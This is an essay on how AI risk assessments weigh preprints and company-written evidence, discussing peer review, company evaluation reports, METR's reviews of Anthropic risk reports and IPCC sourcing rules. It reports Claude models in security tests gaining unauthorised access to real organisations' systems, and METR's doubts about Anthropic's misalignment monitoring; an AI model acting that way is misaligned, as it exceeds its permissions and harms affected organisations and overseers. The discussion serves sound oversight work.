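Most computer science preprints do eventually appear in a reviewed venue. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, took all 141,961 computer science preprints that authors first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017 and looked for published versions in three steps:

1. For 28.7%, arXiv's own records already named a journal, a conference or a publisher's identifier.
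2. For another 37.0%, they found a publication with the same title and first author in one of two large databases.
3. For the rest, they trained a language model to recognise when two different titles belonged to the same paper, and required the preprint's first author to be among the authors of the match. This added 11.4%.

Lin and colleagues found that 77% of the preprints they studied were published after peer review. The first two steps of their method are fairly safe, but the model used in the third was right on only 78% of its test cases, so the 11.4% it added is a rougher figure. They collected the data in 2019, so the results are older than their date suggests. The publication rate fell over the decade they studied, and the newest preprints had had less than two years to get through review.

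The publication rate so far is lower for preprints cited in comments to US agencies, at 43.5% (401 of 921). Tran and colleagues compare this with the 66% that Lin and colleagues found published under unchanged titles, and attribute the difference to recent preprints having had less time to be published. The gap is wider against Lin and colleagues' full figure of 77%, which includes preprints whose titles changed. Delay probably explains much of the gap, but some of these preprints may never have been submitted to a journal or conference.

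A preprint without a published version may be under review or waiting to be resubmitted after a rejection. Its authors may have given up on it, or never submitted it. Company technical reports are often never submitted, because a company doesn't need a journal to announce a model. ADADELTA, a 2012 preprint on a method for training neural networks, had more than 3,000 citations when Lin and colleagues checked, and they found no published version.

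Readers can rarely tell which of these applies. NeurIPS keeps the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors choose to release them. Lin and colleagues inferred a rejection when a preprint's arXiv record said "submitted to" a journal and they found no published version, but the authors could equally have withdrawn the paper or published it under an unrecognizably different title.

Even a known rejection is weak evidence against a paper, because a second committee would have a 15% chance of accepting it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), by the chairs of the 2014 conference, traced 680 of the rejected papers to other outlets. Among the accepted papers, high reviewer scores were a poor guide to later citations.

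Researchers also post papers earlier than they used to. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 people, nearly all of them academics in AI and human-computer interaction, and nine described preprints as a norm of their field. One interviewee said that language-processing researchers were posting papers after acceptance a year or two earlier, but now post at any time because ACL has dropped its anonymity period. An assessment's share of preprints can therefore rise even if the quality of the research stays the same, because papers that would once have reached arXiv with a conference's name on them now arrive months earlier without one.

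### What a review-only rule would leave out

The 2026 safety report cites both the preprint and the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, and the time between the two shows how long review takes. DeepSeek issued no system card, so its technical report is the nearest equivalent.

| Date in 2025 | What appeared | Peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | The model, with DeepSeek's technical report | No |
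| 29 January | Scores on reasoning puzzles from ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI tests | No |
| 31 January | A Cisco test in which R1 blocked none of 50 harmful requests | No |
| 23 April | Tests of DeepSeek's models on clinical decisions, in *Nature Medicine* | Yes |
| 17 September | DeepSeek's own paper on R1, in *Nature* | Yes |

If only peer-reviewed sources were allowed, an assessment written in the summer of 2025 could have covered how well R1 handled medical cases, but not DeepSeek's account of how it trained the model or Cisco's evidence that the model would answer dangerous questions. Cisco sells AI security products, so its result needed checking, but anyone could download R1 and repeat the test. A government would have wanted to know about Cisco's result in February.

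*Nature*'s referees asked for more information, and DeepSeek added details about its training data and the model's safety. Getting a company to disclose more may be the most useful thing reviewers do for a company paper, because they can make publication depend on it.

A rule requiring peer review would have left the 2026 safety report with almost nothing on newer models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its system card on 29 September 2025. The 2021 NeurIPS review took four months, from 28 May to 28 September. On that timetable, a study submitted on the model's release date would have received its decision on 30 January 2026, four days before the safety report came out and well after its writers had to finish. Testing the model and writing up the results would have pushed the decision later still.

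*AI Safety for Everyone*, a review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), gives an idea of what an assessment based mainly on peer-reviewed work would look like. They searched two databases of largely peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added some influential preprints by following citations, and ended up with 383 papers. The most common subject was errors caused by noisy or unusual data. The least common of their eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on AI systems that resist correction or change their own code.

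Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms explain part of this, because "robust" brings in much research on noisy data. But they also acknowledge that their focus on peer-reviewed work excludes "a significant portion of the AI safety landscape", including company research and papers that first appear on arXiv. The UN panel's September 2026 brief on loss of control would have had very little to cite if it had been limited to peer-reviewed work.

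### A preprint that MIT disowned

One prominent case supports waiting before relying on a preprint. In late 2024 an economics doctoral student at MIT released a preprint about a large American company that gave an AI tool to about a thousand of its materials scientists. It reported that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials. Two well-known MIT economists praised the work and newspapers covered it. On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. It asked arXiv to withdraw the preprint and told the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where the student had submitted it, that the paper should not be published.

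The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, before there was any public sign of trouble with this preprint. Readers of any assessment from those months therefore have reason to check whether its statements about AI and scientific discovery rest on the preprint. arXiv can put a notice on a withdrawn paper's page, but a PDF that cites the paper does not change unless its publisher issues a correction.

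A rule admitting only peer-reviewed sources would have kept the preprint out of an assessment, but mainly by delaying its use. The journal's referees didn't expose the problem. According to press reports, a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked the two economists how the tool worked and why he had never heard of the laboratory, and they took his questions to MIT when they couldn't answer them. Waiting a few months gives people like him time to read a paper, with or without referees. Writers could get some of the same protection by treating a striking result with caution until someone outside the project has examined the data.

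### arXiv's rule on surveys and position papers

arXiv itself began to require prior review for some papers on 31 October 2025. Its computer science section now accepts surveys (which summarise existing research) and position papers (which argue for a view) only if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. Authors have to show proof, and review by a workshop usually isn't enough. arXiv explained that language models had made such papers quick to write, and that its volunteer moderators were receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them little more than lists of references.

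Conferences have the same problem. NeurIPS found that Pangram's software rated far more submissions to its 2026 position paper track as almost entirely AI-written than submissions to its track on evaluations and datasets. arXiv's rule leaves the sorting of such papers to conferences that are already short of reviewers. Submissions to ICML alone rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

An arXiv link to a computer science survey from 2026 probably means that the paper has passed review somewhere, but a link to a research paper still doesn't show whether it has been reviewed. There seem to be exceptions, since the 2026 safety report, an unreviewed survey, appeared on arXiv after the rule took effect. The rule would not have kept the MIT preprint off arXiv, because that paper was in economics and appeared to report original data.

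### What an assessment's own reviewers can catch

An assessment can make up for some of the missing peer review because its own experts read the draft. They are well placed to notice overstatement and missing context, since the evidence they need is public. A cybersecurity specialist reading the UN panel's box on Claude Mythos Preview could have pointed to AISLE's tests of small models, and any reader could have corrected the Firefox percentage with simple arithmetic.

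These experts mostly read the assessment's text, however, and few will open many of the 1,451 sources behind it. Software can do part of the checking. The automated search by Zhao and colleagues matched 95% of references at the first attempt. At that rate, a person would need to look up about 70 of the 1,451. Running the search again shortly before publication could also flag withdrawn papers.

Undisclosed data are much harder to deal with. Specialist knowledge sometimes helps, as it did with the materials preprint, but a false result that looks plausible will usually get past both an assessment's experts and a journal's referees, since both see only what the authors chose to report. Outsiders could test R1 within days of its release, but they could not check Anthropic's figure on the automated intrusion without the company's logs.

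## What company authorship says about a source

Developers run most of the tests that their own system cards report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them, and 68% were internal. Company-funded papers also receive more citations than others, so a mistake in one can spread to many later papers.

A company document can mislead by drawing conclusions that the results don't support, by testing a model in a way that makes a reassuring score likely, or by leaving out unwelcome results. Detecting these problems takes different kinds of access. Anyone can compare a conclusion with the results printed beside it. Checking a test means running it again, which takes access to the model and some skill. Only someone who has seen the unpublished material can tell what was left out.

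### A documented case of each

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in that version just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

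The public sentence wasn't false, but Anthropic had kept an important doubt of its own out of it. METR's reviewers thought it plausible, in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Meta's cybersecurity tests are an example of favourable test design. Meta concluded from them that a model lacked dangerous skills. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, meaning the tools, instructions and number of attempts a model is given to show what it can do. The score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100% (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*). According to Stein-Perlman, the model did lack dangerous cyber skills, but Meta's tests couldn't have established that. Meta may not have wanted a low score,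 since weak elicitation is also less work, and a reader can't tell from the result whether the cause was carelessness or self-interest.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion than its results supported. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each person is 6% of the sample. METR (2026) also objected to the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and said the argument overlooked the danger of a large speed-up in AI research before full automation.

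### Evaluation reports without a threshold

Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for dangerous capabilities in the first half of 2025. The companies used these tests to argue that their models were safe enough to release. His main complaint is that the companies mostly didn't explain what score would have counted as dangerous or why, which a reader needs to know to follow the argument from the scores to the conclusion.

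OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning that the test might soon be unable to tell strong models apart. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its models fell just short of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain how the scores led to that judgment. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and that Opus 4 might not be, but mostly didn't explain what its thresholds meant.

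The cybersecurity results had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI didn't say what score it would have considered worrying. Anthropic gave no score for Opus 4 on one group of network challenges, saying only that it did "generally" better than a predecessor that had passed two out of three. Stein-Perlman accepts that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, though the company named no threshold either.

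When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that it no longer considered its version of LAB-Bench, a biology test, valid for ruling out danger. In its report on Claude 4, it used the test again and put the models below the threshold without mentioning the earlier statement, an omission that is harder to excuse than an unclear threshold.

The criticism that explanations are missing is strong because anyone can check it by reading the reports. Stein-Perlman also argues that companies systematically underestimate their models' capabilities through poor elicitation, but describes the supporting examples as cherry-picked, since the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis.

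None of the three companies appears to have replied in the comments under the post. One commenter defended their high thresholds, arguing that a model can do well on current tests and still be of little practical use, because the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, which found no significant benefit from AI, gives this some support. But the companies didn't make this argument in their reports, and doing so would have meant admitting that their tests reveal little about real danger.

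Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is much more explicit. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) makes eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It then lists limitations, starting with the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than the company believes. Readers can at least see which step to dispute. A month later, Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, still found companies' claims about loss of control "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

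### Company scores and outside scores

Direct comparisons are scarce, because an outsider has to run the same test on the same model. Stein-Perlman gives two, and a third case in which a company rescored its own results:

| Test | Score first published or reported by the company | Other score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | The tester and the setup |
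| A set of cybersecurity tests, with a Meta model | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) | Better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's only test of AI research skills | About 0.15 | About 0.72 (also Google DeepMind) | Several attempts instead of one |

In the Google DeepMind case, the entire difference comes from the counting method. The effect can be large even for a weak model. If a model solves a task in 15% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or 80%. Both figures are correct. The 15% is what a user can expect from a single try, while the 80% is closer to what a determined person could get by trying repeatedly and keeping the best result. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts for this reason, but later reported results from one attempt.

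Elicitation seems to account for the whole gap in Meta's case too. The RE-Bench gap is harder to explain. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, but didn't say why. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He may be right, but without a description of both setups, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from elicitation and how much from legitimate differences in method. The gap of 0.30 between the two testers was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between Sonnet 3.6 and its successor, which scored 0.24.

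The company's original figure was lower in all three cases, so a company's score on a dangerous-capability test is best read as a minimum. The usual gap between that score and the true figure is unknown, because Stein-Perlman was looking for examples of underestimation.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. METR used it to estimate that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic might have understated its earlier scores, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Understating the earlier scores would have made Anthropic's older models look weaker than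 they were and its recent progress look faster.

### Accepting a conclusion without its support

In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. They accepted the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

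These judgments are consistent with one another. For a catastrophe of this kind, a model has to be able to cause it, has to try, and has to get past the safeguards. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, gives the risk. Here are two people who reach the same figure for different reasons, with invented numbers:

| | Model is able | Model tries | Safeguards fail | Risk |
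|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Reviewer | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 0.01% |

The company and the reviewer both put the risk at 0.01%. The reviewer rejects the company's argument that the model behaves well and has strong safeguards, and bases its own estimate on the model being too weak to do the damage. If the next model had a 10% chance of being able to do it, the company's estimate would stay at 0.01%, but the reviewer's would rise to 1%. An assessment could therefore cite METR's review as evidence that the risk was low in July 2026, but not that Anthropic's safeguards are strong or that a later model is safe.

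METR had reached similarly divided verdicts before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, found several of the supporting claims weak and relied in part on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the February conclusion about automated research if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests and because there were no public reports of the model automating research in a key field.

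Reasons like these weaken over time. Limited ability is less reassuring as models get stronger, and an unreleased model has no record of public use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded summary, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also says the company is less sure than before about automated research, because models now score near the top of its best task-based tests.

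### What companies do with outside findings

METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report after its review. Outsiders rarely see a developer respond to an evaluation, according to *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center. Stephen Casper and three colleagues there collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might count as safety hazards under developers' own published frameworks, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

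For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

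The 86% covers any findings that companies ignored, but also any that they fixed quietly or addressed by announcing a new safeguard without crediting the outside tester. Companies sometimes have a good reason not to describe a repair, because the description can help attackers find the remaining weaknesses. But the figure does show how little a reader can infer from a developer's later documents. If a new system card doesn't mention a weakness that outsiders found in the previous model, the company may have fixed it or may have left it out.

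### What only developers can see

Developers have unreleased models, usage logs and training records that outsiders can't see. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, covers Claude Mythos 5 and a system named only as "Model 2". An assessment that excluded company sources would have almost nothing to report about such a system.

The advantage is clearest in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During security tests built by an outside partner, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the models online, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three such incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident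 in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

No outsider could have done this search. Anthropic gained little commercially from the result and admitted that its first search had failed, so its report of four incidents is more credible than a favourable finding from the same company would be. Its statement that there were no others is weaker evidence, because it serves the company's interest and depends on the company's own logs and model. The fourth incident was found during preparation for METR's investigation, so even a very large internal search benefited from an outside request for data.

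In its August risk report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists other admissions, including that the company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents work with access to sensitive resources. Such admissions are good evidence of the faults they describe, but much weaker evidence that a company has disclosed all its faults. A company can also gain trust by admitting a few faults.

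### Degrees of independence

An evaluator with no product to sell can still depend on a developer for access, money or permission to publish. METR is a good example because it describes its terms with developers in some detail, and those terms vary by project.

For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. METR investigated much more deeply for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. This time Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said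 the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but readers cannot check it.

METR therefore learned more from the second project but could show readers less of what it learned. It was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the rest. Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. By that standard, the November assessment is a less independent source for its readers than METR's tests of public models, even though METR had far better access for it.

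Evaluators may also soften what they write. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that it had sometimes held back unflattering claims and had set a high bar for contesting redactions. Payment was not a direct reason in Anthropic's case, since METR took none for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. However, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate them.

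Personal ties are harder to measure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a serious objection to treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one to using it as a source, since METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning.

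The dependence extends well beyond METR. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Both *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describe the present system as dependent on companies' goodwill. An evaluator that hopes to work with a company again has a reason to avoid conflict with it, even if nobody asks it to. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that some evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their work, covering access, pay that depends on the outcome, and when to withdraw from a case.

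Developers also try to influence outsiders' methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing tests and points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. The advice may well be sound, because developers know a lot about getting their models to perform well. But if every outside tester adopted one developer's methods, their results would be a weaker check on that developer's own tests.

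### Which way the error runs

Whether a company-written source is likely to overstate or understate a model's capabilities depends on what the company wants from the document. Companies use launch material to sell a model, which gives them a reason to present high capability scores. This was the concern with the UN panel's box on cyber skills. But if a test result might oblige the company to delay the same model or add costly safeguards, it has a reason to prefer low scores.

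In a letter to Congress, Anthropic played down the danger of the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. It attributed them to a configuration error, not to misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later retreated from the letter and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better. The configuration error was real and explains how the models got online. Whether it also explains what they did there is a separate question, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer.

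A company can also gain from playing up a danger, for instance if it wants rules that would bind its competitors or wants its product to seem powerful. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and named AI's growing part in building its own successors as his first concern. Anthropic's public risk report a month earlier had given a modest estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research ("not yet by a factor of 2"), though a reader who knew of Amodei's concern might have expected an exaggerated one.

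## Rules for admitting and labelling such sources

Assessment writers can exclude a doubtful source, admit it with a label, admit it only if separate evidence supports it, or admit it and state lower confidence in the resulting finding. They can also combine these approaches.

| Choice | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Unchecked claims becoming findings | The newest evidence, and admissions that only a company can make | The claim returns through another document that repeats it |
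| Admit with a label | Readers taking a company's claim for an outside finding | Sorting every source by the same rule | Readers miss the label, or a summary drops it |
| Admit only with corroboration | One party's word becoming an official finding | Time, and silence about models that outsiders can't test | Two sources that look separate share the same data |
| Admit with lower confidence | Weak evidence sounding as firm as strong evidence | An expert judgement on every finding | Writers are too generous, or readers misunderstand the grades |

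### Excluding sources

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford, describes the dilemma of whether to require peer review. The requirement excludes the most current information, much of which only companies have, but without it an assessment's writers have to decide for themselves which unreviewed documents to trust.

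Peer review is also a poor filter for company influence. Requiring it would admit DeepSeek's own paper on R1, because *Nature* published it, and exclude METR's blog posts. Banning company documents would address influence more directly, but it would exclude Anthropic's admission that its first search had missed a fourth security incident, which no outsider could have reported.

An assessment can easily break either ban by accident. When the UN panel cites the 2026 safety report for a statement that originally came from Google, no company appears in the reference, so a rule applied only to the reference list would not exclude the statement.

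### The climate panel's procedure

The IPCC has long admitted work without peer review, provided its authors check it. Under the rules for its 2007 report, an author who wanted to use such a source had to start a five-step process:

1. The chapter's authors assessed the quality and validity of the source.
2. They sent a copy to the co-chairs of their working group, with details of who wrote it, whether the underlying data were public, and whom to contact about it.
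3. The co-chairs indexed the copies and gave them to any reviewer who asked.
4. Review editors, who oversaw how authors handled comments, checked that chapters chose and used such sources consistently.
5. The reference list included the source with a note that it was unpublished.

The authors skipped the first step in the chapter on Asia in Working Group II's 2007 volume, which stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The source was a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF. WWF had taken the date, which no peer-reviewed study supported, from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist* based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain.

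According to the next sentence of the chapter, the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. These figures match a 1996 report by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, but he was writing about all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350. The Himalayan glaciers cover only a small fraction of 500,000 square kilometres.

Before publication, one reviewer pointed out that the glaciers could not both disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres, and the Japanese government asked how confident the authors were. The passage stayed in, and the IPCC acknowledged the error only in January 2010, when it called the estimates "poorly substantiated" and said that the authors had not properly applied its standards.

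The error did not appear in the volume's summary for policymakers. Because it involved no company, a rule against industry sources would not have prevented it. Anyone who opened the WWF report and followed its reference would have found the error within an hour or so.

The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its August 2010 report, *Climate Change Assessments*, opposed a ban on unreviewed literature because the IPCC would lose valuable information. It found that authors had not always followed the existing procedure and had rarely flagged unreviewed sources. It recommended that the IPCC:

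- enforce the procedure and give authors more specific guidance on judging such sources
- list the types of literature that are unacceptable
- flag unpublished and unreviewed sources in its reports
- make sure that authors respond properly to reviewers' main comments
- explain the basis for its statements of confidence, since Working Group II had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them.

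Member governments revised the rules in 2010 and 2011. Authors now give priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists, and have an "extra responsibility" to check anything else. Reports from governments, companies and research institutions remain acceptable. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications are not acceptable. Authors have to supply copies of sources only if the public can't get them.

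The IPCC did not adopt the flag. Its new rules put all sources into one reference list and dropped the old requirement to mark unpublished ones, so it labels its sources less than the *International AI Safety Report* does.

The climate procedure's ban on blogs would also work badly for AI. It would have removed Mozilla's post about Firefox from the UN panel's box on cyber capabilities. It would also have excluded the main evidence against the box's claims, Fort's article testing small models on the same flaws. Anthropic's system cards would have stayed because they count as industry reports. The useful part of the procedure is the duty to examine each source and keep a record that reviewers can ask for.

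### What the AI assessments have published

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the safety report's only published rules on sources. It accepts that "not all sources used will be peer-reviewed" because the field moves quickly, but says that reports should cite only "high-quality sources". It also says that reports should acknowledge the limitations of their evidence and be open about their sources and contributors' interests.

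These are principles more than a procedure. The UK government did not define "high-quality", make anyone responsible for checking sources, or say what to do when the only evidence comes from a company. The chair has the final say on content, including wording, though the provision for recording dissenting views could in principle cover a dispute about a source.

The rules covered the two versions of the first report, and the UK government said they should be reviewed before later reports. No revised rules appear to be public. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe how reviewers commented on the text and say the report used evidence published before December 2025, but they give no criteria for admitting sources. They also thank one person for help with "quality control and formatting of citations", but don't say what the quality control covered.

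The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI seems to have published no rule on sources. It describes its mandate, working process, independence and next steps in its preliminary report, but does not explain in those passages how members choose or weigh sources. Its mandate refers only to general principles such as "scientific credibility and rigor".

According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles when they founded the panel, and adopted a vague resolution that did not say how it would set its working methods. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules. Leaving the rules to the AI panel's scientists avoids the political bargaining a plenary would bring, but this is an advantage only if the scientists set rules and publish them.

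Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University made a similar criticism in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the preliminary report came out. They object that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies on evidence from developers without explaining how it corrects for the problem. They ask for a published method for assessing evidence and settling disagreements, declarations of interest by every panel member, and standard wording for levels of confidence.

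Their criticism fits the cyber box much better than it fits the doubling time for the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which is a weak example. They count it as "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", but METR ran those tests itself. "Developer-adjacent" may refer to METR's working and social ties to AI companies. A published method would have to specify whether such ties matter for a test that any outsider with access to the model could repeat.

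The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sometimes warns readers about company claims. In its chapter on the economy, it says that "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, is a reason to treat headline deployment figures with caution. A few lines later, it uses OpenAI's user numbers and names the company in a footnote. Warning readers and naming the source is good practice, but without a rule it depends on who drafted the chapter.

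### How well the asterisk works

The asterisk is the only systematic label in either assessment. Bengio and colleagues print it in both the main text and the reference list. In the section on biological weapons, for example, "(33\*)" follows the sentence about Anthropic's study. But they explain the label only at the head of the references, on page 157. Near the front of the report, an asterisk beside "Advisers to the Chair" has a different meaning.

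The executive summary has no citations, and neither do the "Key information" boxes that open each section, so the asterisk disappears from the parts that busy officials are most likely to read. Sometimes the attribution in words disappears too:

| Place in the 2026 safety report | How it presents the evidence on attackers' use of AI |
|---|---|
| List of key developments | Credits security analyses by AI companies |
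| Executive summary | States as fact that criminal and state-associated attackers use AI |
| "Key information" box on cyberattacks | Says there is "strong evidence" |
| Main text of the same section | Credits AI developers' analyses for the state-linked groups, with four asterisked references |

The box also mentions the largely automated intrusion that Anthropic reported, but credits nobody for the account.

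Even readers who know what the asterisk means learn little from it about how far sources support each other. A report by the security firm CrowdStrike has the same mark as reports by OpenAI and Google, although CrowdStrike has no stake in their models and can partly corroborate their claims. A sentence with three asterisks might rest on one company's account repeated three times or on three separate investigations. The asterisk also doesn't show whether a source was peer reviewed or who funded it, and the writers applied it inconsistently.

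With very little effort, the writers could explain the asterisk on the "About this Report" page and require any finding in a summary to keep the attribution it has in the main text. The second change matters more, because "according to AI companies" is clear to someone who has never seen the reference list.

### Requiring more than the vendor's word

Ottenheimer, writing on flyingpenguin, proposes a stricter rule for the UN panel's annual report: "no capability claim enters a UN scientific assessment on vendor citation alone". He was responding to the box on Claude Mythos Preview, which is a good test of the rule.

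Requiring a second source would probably have improved the statements about old software flaws, which the panel could have kept by citing the OpenBSD and FFmpeg projects. In looking for one, the panel would probably also have found Fort's tests.

The rule needs a definition of "vendor". In the case of the Firefox figures, Anthropic makes the model and Mozilla doesn't, so citing Mozilla's post would satisfy the rule's literal wording. Ottenheimer clearly doesn't intend that, since he describes Mozilla and Anthropic as part of one "closed circle". The rule would have to cover parties with the same interest in a claim, and someone would have to judge who they are.

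The score of 83.1% on the CyberGym test raises Pouget and colleagues' dilemma again. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so hardly anyone else could have repeated the test. Under Ottenheimer's rule, the panel would have left the score out and perhaps said nothing about how the newest model performed on a standard test. Governments could easily take that omission to mean that nothing had changed. Contrary to the rule's purpose, a company could also keep a capability out of UN reports by refusing outside access.

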